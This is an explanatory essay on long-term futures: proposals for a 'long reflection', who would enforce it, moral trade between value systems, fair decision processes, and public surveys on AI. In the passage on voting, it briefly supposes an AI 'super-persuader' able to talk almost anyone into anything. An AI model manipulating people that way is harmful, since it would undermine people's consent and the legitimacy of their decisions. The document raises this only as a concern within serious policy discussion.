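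Goldstein and Salib think existing liberal institutions already keep good futures open, because elections, separate branches of government and individual rights prevent any one group from dominating the rest. They doubt that the many groups in a liberal society would agree to hand permanent power to a single institution. They also suggest that liberal societies have been conducting a long reflection for centuries, since their citizens keep arguing about what is valuable and revising their conclusions. If so, it's unclear what the proposal adds.

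It adds at least a concern with timing. Ordinary politics reached a decent conclusion about child labour only after several generations of children had worked in mills. That delay was terrible, but the law could still change. If the first company to reach the asteroids or another star could hold its claim forever, the same slow process would reach its conclusion too late. Goldstein and Salib would answer that early owners, like Standard Oil, rarely stay on top because trade and competition move resources to whoever can use them best. That is reassuring only if later governments can break up a monopoly, and a government on Earth might struggle to break up one that is light years away.

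### Who would enforce the wait

The economist Robin Hanson objects mainly to the power it would take to prevent lasting change. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of his post, he points out that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. For instance, no one decided that English should become the language of international science, but reversing that now would be very hard. To prevent all such changes for centuries, people would need a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to stop nuclear wars and pandemics.

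Stocker argues that the order of the stages is wrong. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is a question people are supposed to settle during the reflection. He also expects rivals to cheat. A country that thinks the first explorers will own the galaxy has a reason to launch early, and holding back becomes less worthwhile as a launch by someone else seems more likely. If ten powers each have only a 0.1% chance a year of breaking the agreement, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep it going. An authority able to stop every launch for that long would have the main fault of Society B.

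Economic growth makes the problem harder. Goldstein and Salib calculate that at 3% a year an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect for 200 years before such a change would have to prevent that growth in the meantime. Very slow growth would only delay the change, since even at 0.1% a year an economy would be some 22,000 times larger after 10,000 years.

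These objections are strong against a wait that is long and covers everything. Defenders have mostly responded by giving up one or the other.

AI can shorten the wait. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal, and AI could do a vast amount of the thinking quickly. MacAskill agrees that the process might not take long in calendar time. But Stocker points out that people could still make irreversible mistakes while they were building the machine. Goldstein and Salib add that forcing people to obey the machine's conclusions would be illiberal, but people who are free to ignore them may do so whenever the conclusions are surprising. The subtitle of Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), published by Forethought, raises a third difficulty: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Perhaps people can learn some of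 what they need to know about a way of life only by living it.

Defenders can also narrow the wait to a few irreversible acts. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did something like this. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither confirmed nor cancelled those claims, but it banned new ones while it was in force. It has held for more than sixty years without a world government. But it has been easy to keep because hardly anyone could have made money in Antarctica, and a similar ban on claiming star systems might be harder to keep if they are worth much more.

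*Why viatopia is important* mentions a related idea of MacAskill's, "bootstrapping to viatopia", in which society repeatedly postpones its major decisions for a short time. Countries that would never agree to leave space alone for 10,000 years might agree to do so for twenty, and then decide again with better information. This requires much less power at any one moment. Values could still drift in the meantime, but only someone who wanted to freeze today's values would object to drift as such, and the reflection was supposed to improve on them.

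A narrow wait still needs enforcement against a determined cheat. On the similar problem of who should build superintelligence, MacAskill would be less worried by a coalition of democracies than by the United States acting alone, because several governments are unlikely to all become authoritarian. A coalition might be a safer enforcer for the same reason. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 0.03%. The chance that at least one would is 67%, though, and a cause that affects one democracy may well affect the others. When Wiblin said that an international project to build superintelligence would have to get rid of its competitors, MacAskill accepted that there is "a huge tension" between this and his wish to spread power widely.

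### Time for safety and time for values

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies and for companies and countries to coordinate on how fast they develop AI. These measures are meant to buy time, mainly for safety. Evaluators can try to find out whether a system will break into other people's computers, but they can't settle questions such as whether digital minds should have votes or who should own the asteroids.

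In the option-value example, time spent on safety lowers the risk of losing everything, while time spent on reflection raises the chance of choosing rightly. Time for safety is easier to ask for because people who disagree about nearly everything can want it, and because, at least in principle, it ends when the system is safe enough to use. But people can solve every technical problem during a slowdown and still understand no better what to do next.

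Even a pause for safety has proved hard to keep up. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win a company's customers and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Governments may be more able to slow down. In an October 2026 article for Forethought, Avi Parrack argued that the United States has enough of a lead to do so because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

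If companies struggle to wait a few weeks when the danger is to their own customers, it is hard to be optimistic about waiting several decades for the sake of moral philosophy. Companies are under stronger pressure, though, because a company that pauses loses sales now, whereas no one yet loses anything by not owning another solar system. An agreement about space might be easiest to reach while that is still true.

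### Whether anyone leaves a waystation

Stocker asks why people who were enjoying a 10,000-year conversation would ever want to stop. Hanson gives more worrying reasons the conversation might not end. After many generations in a society devoted to debate, people could come to see a lack of change as normal and even ideal. And if ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

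One reader of the Forethought newsletter proposes viatopia "all the way down", a society that always stays open to improvement and never gives a final answer about how to live. This is attractive as an attitude, since a society can act on its best guess and still be willing to change its mind. But it doesn't work as a rule for every action, because some good things require commitment. A tenant who rents by the month for forty years so that she can leave at any time never gets to plant an orchard, and a couple who promise to stay together for as long as it seems like a good idea haven't made the commitment of marrying for life.

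How bad it would be to stay at the waystation depends on how good the waystation is. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to resources, a society that debates forever on one planet misses nearly all the value it could have achieved, but for someone who thinks a society needs only so much, it may already have enough.

An expiry date would address part of Hanson's worry. If a ban on settling space lapsed after fifty years unless a majority voted to renew it, a small group could no longer keep it in force by blocking its repeal. The ban on mining in Antarctica has a weaker provision, which lets any of the main parties to the treaty call a conference to review it from 2048. But with a fixed expiry date, rivals would know when the ban might end and could have their rockets ready by then.

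## Who decides what counts as success

Before a vote on whether to renew a ban on settling space, someone would have to decide who could vote. Countries with rockets would expect a say, and countries without them would also have a good case for one. Every criterion for success raises the same problem, because people who disagree about what makes a future good will also disagree about which criterion to use. One response is that a transformation succeeds only if people decide on it fairly.

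### Three versions of the claim

The strongest view is that a fair process is all there is to success. John Rawls illustrated this kind of view with gambling. If people place fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each of them ends up with is fair, because there is no other standard for the result. The weakest view is that a fair process is only a good means to a good result. Rawls's example here was a criminal trial, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but sometimes fails even when everyone follows the rules. A middle view is that a fair process is one part of success, along with things like health and freedom.

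Suppose a country has ninety million humans and ten million digital minds that feel and think much as humans do. All of them vote after a long and honest debate, and the humans use their majority to make the digital minds their property. Someone who thinks success requires only a fair process must either call this a success or find something unfair in the vote. They could say that no fair process may take away a person's basic rights. But that rule exists because slavery is a terrible outcome, so they would still be judging outcomes.

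Suppose a scientist secretly releases a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. If only the process matters, she has failed as badly as if she had released a plague. If process matters only as a means to good outcomes, she did nothing wrong except risk a bad one. Most people would probably say that she had no right to do it but that the world is much better for it. The view that fairness is one part of success fits both cases best, though it doesn't settle how many lives a fair decision is worth.

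*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives four reasons for letting people take part in political decisions. Voters contribute information, they make sure their interests count, taking part may be good in itself, and voters are more likely to see the decision as legitimate. A superintelligent AI that knew more than all the voters combined, and could predict what each of them wanted, might remove the first two reasons. Someone who values voting only for its results should then be willing to give it up, so anyone who still thinks people would lose something must value taking part for its own sake.

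AI could also make a vote meaningless. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and suggest that consent might count only if the person had an equally capable AI adviser. *Democracy and anthropic risk* defines democracy as collective choice that includes everyone and avoids imposing values from outside. By that definition, the people of Society B, whose rulers designed them to be content, couldn't approve those rulers democratically even by a unanimous vote. But parents also shape their children's values, so the definition needs some way to distinguish raising children from imposing values on them.

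Even "one person, one vote" is hard to apply to minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom and colleagues mention a system in which a voter who creates a new person has to share their vote with that person. A mind that made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. The rule would also apply to human children, so someone with many siblings would have less of a vote than an only child.

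### Whether people would come to agree

Who decides would matter less if everyone who thought carefully enough reached the same correct view and acted on it. Even a world dictator might then bring about a wonderful future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that such agreement is unlikely, though it reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed otherwise.

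People agree on a great deal, but much of that agreement is only about means, such as health and money. Some agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church long endorsed polygamy, and the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close only because they have not had much chance to diverge. Whether more reflection would drive their views far apart or bring them together depends on whether ethics has right answers that people can find.

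Much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted equal rights for women, which seems to suggest that societies' values tend to improve over time. Forethought doubts that this is strong evidence, because modern values shaped the people who now judge them to be better. The trend may also have depended on who industrialised first, who won the Second World War, or an economy that needed educated workers. That need will disappear if machines take over the work.

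Much of the progress also happened because people who suffered an injustice organised against it. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise, nor could digital minds designed never to complain.

Better reasoning would settle some disputes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and good enough evidence could lead them to agree. An AI could also point out contradictions that people would recognise as mistakes. But people who start from different values may reason perfectly and still reach different conclusions.

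People may also not want to follow the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Suppose a man suspects that, after years of thought, he would decide to give the money for his wife's birthday present to strangers. He will probably buy the present anyway. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and people might choose their AI advisers in the same way.

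Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, it may well be so strange that people would learn it and not care, or avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, people have little reason to arrive at exactly the same moral views. Even two hedonists might disagree about which of countless unfamiliar experiences was the most pleasant.

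The dilemma is strongest for those who think that small moral differences are enough to lose most of the future's value. Someone with an easygoing view, on which many different futures are nearly as good as possible, can be much more hopeful, because people need to agree only roughly.

Wealth may not do much to make people pursue the good either. According to Forethought, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is some evidence against the idea that people give away most of what they have once they are rich enough, though someone who owned a galaxy would be far richer than today's billionaires and might give more.

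### A bargain between two moral views

People who never agree can still trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Toby Ord calls this *moral trade*.

For a larger example with made-up numbers, suppose two groups are dividing 1,000 galaxies. One group, the homebodies, mainly wants the Milky Way to become a common-sense utopia. That would give them 90 of a possible 100 points, and they would get the other 10 by running the remaining galaxies the same way. The other group, the expansionists, wants as many happy lives as possible, so each galaxy is worth 0.1 points to them.

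| Arrangement | Homebodies | Expansionists |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets half of every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| Homebodies get the Milky Way, expansionists get the rest | 90 | 99.9 |

The bargain gives both groups nearly everything they want, and it could work even if the homebodies were a tiny minority. If they started with 1% of every galaxy, they would have 1 point. They could trade their share of the other 999 galaxies, almost ten galaxies in total, for the rest of the Milky Way. That would raise their score to 90 points and the expansionists' from 99 to 99.9.

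Moral trade works best between people who want different things. Two religions that each wanted every galaxy to worship their own god would have nothing to trade, even though their values might look very similar to an outsider. Forethought expects the same problem between many linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources. Groups can sometimes share resources instead. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might build a society whose members have plenty of both.

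### Threats, concentrated power and majority bans

Suppose the homebodies would lose 100 points if someone filled a distant galaxy with tormented animals, and the expansionists don't care about animals. After the bargain, the expansionists threaten to do this unless they also get half of the Milky Way. If the homebodies give in, they fall from 90 points to 45. If they refuse and the expansionists carry out the threat, they fall to −10. Either way, they end up with less than the 50 points they would have had if each group had taken half of everything. The expansionists could do this much harm for the sake of only 0.05 points, which is all they would gain from the extra half galaxy.

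Forethought thinks such threats could destroy most of the value of the future on many moral views, especially those that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. It recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice, but admits it hasn't studied the problem closely. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

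Concentrated power also prevents moral trade. If the homebodies owned less than a thousandth of everything, they would have less than one galaxy's worth of holdings, so they couldn't buy the Milky Way at an equal rate. If they owned nothing, they couldn't trade at all.

Concentrating power also makes it less likely that anyone who has it holds the right view. If one person in a hundred holds that view, a random group of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including someone who does, while a random group of five has about a 5% chance. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and the way they gained power may make them less likely to hold it.

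A vote can also prevent a bargain, even if nobody makes threats or seizes power. If the homebodies had 51% of the votes, they could ban all settlement outside the Milky Way. They would still have their 90 points, but the expansionists would have none. Majority rule may do badly when a minority cares a lot about something that hardly matters to everyone else. So people who want the decision to be fair still have to choose between fair procedures.

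Forethought argues that seizing as much power as possible is usually a poor plan, even for someone who expects no agreement about values. If values never converge and a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold, the future would still achieve only about a millionth of what that person considers possible, by Forethought's example figures. If values do tend to converge, the future is worth much more, and ordinary efforts to improve it could achieve more than the power grab. This is a good argument for most people, but it is weaker for someone who already leads a great power and has much better odds of taking control.

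The arguments for trade and convergence raised William MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put its expected value at less than 1% of what it could be. His estimate rose to nearly 10% after he first met some of these arguments, and he settled on 5% to 10% after studying them in more depth. These figures are personal judgements, but they affect his comparison of Surviving and Flourishing. With an 80% chance of survival, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% cuts the advantage of work on Flourishing from 396 times to 36 times.

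### Agreeing on a direction

People who disagree about what an ideal society looks like may still agree on how policy should change. Bostrom and colleagues call their method for finding such agreement a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point represents a political view that someone might hold now, and its arrow shows how new circumstances should change that view, according to the person's own values.

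Suppose somebody gives economic equality a weight of *X* today. Under new circumstances *Y*, they should give it a different weight, *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*). The method is useful only if *f* follows some pattern. If *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) is higher than *X* for both socialists and libertarians, both have a reason to care more about equality than they do now, although they will probably still disagree about how much.

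A basic income shows how this could happen. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Many people now oppose a basic income because it would be expensive and might discourage work. If the cost were that low, and machines did the work, people across the political spectrum would have less reason to oppose it.

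The method produces a list under four headings. Each item deserves more weight than usual if superintelligent AI is coming.

| Heading | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Faster progress, AI safety, preventing disastrous failures to cooperate, keeping order during rapid change |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone, room for values that cost little to satisfy, no needless upheaval in who has wealth and power |
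| Population | Protecting digital minds from mistreatment, planning how many new minds to create |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding, quick decisions, rules that can adapt |

On allocation, Bostrom and colleagues argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of an AI disaster, so she should also share the benefits. They also point out that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, which gives people a reason to agree now to share the gains, much as homeowners buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down.

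In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not interfere with belief. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. Moral trade looks more like a truce, since each group keeps to the bargain for what it gets in return. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help stop groups from breaking their bargains if someone could be trusted to enforce the contracts.

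The vector field method requires less agreement than an overlapping consensus, because people don't have to accept the same principles. It also achieves less, since two people who each walk a mile north are still as far apart as before. And some people may favor opposite directions. Gandhi, who thought machinery was ruining India, would presumably have wanted much slower progress if he had expected superintelligence.

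A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the paper, raised a related doubt. The same facts may matter in barely connected ways to someone who thinks mostly about how much people consume and someone who thinks mostly about dignity and relationships. The items on the list can also conflict. A government that can act quickly and decisively to prevent a disaster may already have concentrated power.

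### The charge that a few people are deciding for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues aim to be fairly neutral between views and interests common "amongst influential actors". Critics of this literature object that most people aren't influential.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the best-known work on existential risk depends on values that few people hold. The paper calls this work the "techno-utopian approach". Its followers hope for beings far more capable than humans, believe that adding happy lives makes the world better, and give the distant future enormous weight. In one survey the paper cites, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Those who add up everyone's welfare are a smaller group still.

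These values affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition puts a society like A in the same category as nuclear extinction, even if that society stayed sustainable and fair for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to object to this.

Funding gives such definitions influence. In an earlier version of the chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million in grants from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, for work on risks from AI up to December 2021.

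Cremer and Kemp also argue that the plan for a long reflection is circular, because humanity's potential has to be protected before the reflection, and nobody can do that without some idea of what would destroy it. Some people would accept worldwide surveillance to stop terrorists from making deadly viruses, while others would think the surveillance had already ruined the future. Cremer and Kemp ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" will have time to think once humanity is safe.

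One proposal is to study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, and to use public deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable. This would make the values behind each estimate easier to see. It wouldn't produce complete agreement, since about a third of people in surveys by Coleman and colleagues did not say that human extinction would be bad.

Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), makes a more radical objection. She thinks philosophers who try to add up wellbeing from a detached point of view can't properly understand injustices such as racism, because that requires knowing their history and how they work. She also objects that wealthy foundations can decide what counts as good without answering to the public. Their tax exemptions leave voters with less public money to decide how to spend.

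The objection about accountability would apply equally to a foundation that Crary agreed with. It doesn't show that wealthy donors' views are false, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority. But they had to persuade parliaments, whereas a foundation can pay for research and advice without persuading anyone outside it. People who hold MacAskill's views have their own reason to take the criticism seriously, because moral trade works only if many different views have some power.

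The same problem arose around 2000, when physicists considered whether experiments at a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of the scientists whom the people in charge chose to consult. A physicist may be the best person to estimate the odds of a disaster, but that gives her no special authority to decide what odds everyone else should accept.

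### What people say they want from AI

Surveys are the easiest way to find out what a wider public thinks, though most recent ones measure how people feel about AI, not what kind of society they want. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians across countries of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. These medians give every country the same weight, whatever its population.

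Americans are more worried about AI than most people. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026 about AI in daily life and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. The same month, GZERO Media (2026) reported a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

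People are more hopeful when asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Majorities in most countries say they do, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is consistent with Pew's results, since a nurse might believe that AI will do more good than harm overall and still worry about her own job. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and have the most trust in their governments to regulate AI.

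The largest study of what people hope for comes from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. In December 2025, its AI interviewer questioned 80,508 users of its model, Claude, in 159 countries. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives the main question: "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The most common type of answer, at 19%, was about doing better work, according to daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Managing daily life and personal transformation each got 14%.

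These people had already chosen to use Claude, so they can't represent people who avoid AI or have no access to it. Claude also sorted their answers into categories. Because the question was about what AI would do "for you", the answers don't show what people want for their society. Someone who wished for help with her accounts, for example, might care far more about preventing war.

Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that hope and alarm mostly exist together within each person rather than dividing people into camps. This matters for designing a fair process, because a referendum for or against AI would force such people to pick a side and would hide much of what they think.

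Anthropic reports that only 15% of the 52,000 Americans it surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Trust in government depends partly on who is in office. In Pew's 2025 survey, conducted while a Republican was president, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% on the Democratic side, according to IT-Online.

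Quick answers to a survey are also a poor guide to what people would think after discussing a question. From 2016 to 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen members spent five weekends hearing evidence about abortion, then recommended relaxing a near-total ban. In a referendum the following year, about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. A similar assembly with members from many countries could consider AI. But Irish voters had the power to act on their assembly's recommendation, and no worldwide electorate could make governments and AI companies follow the recommendations of a global one.
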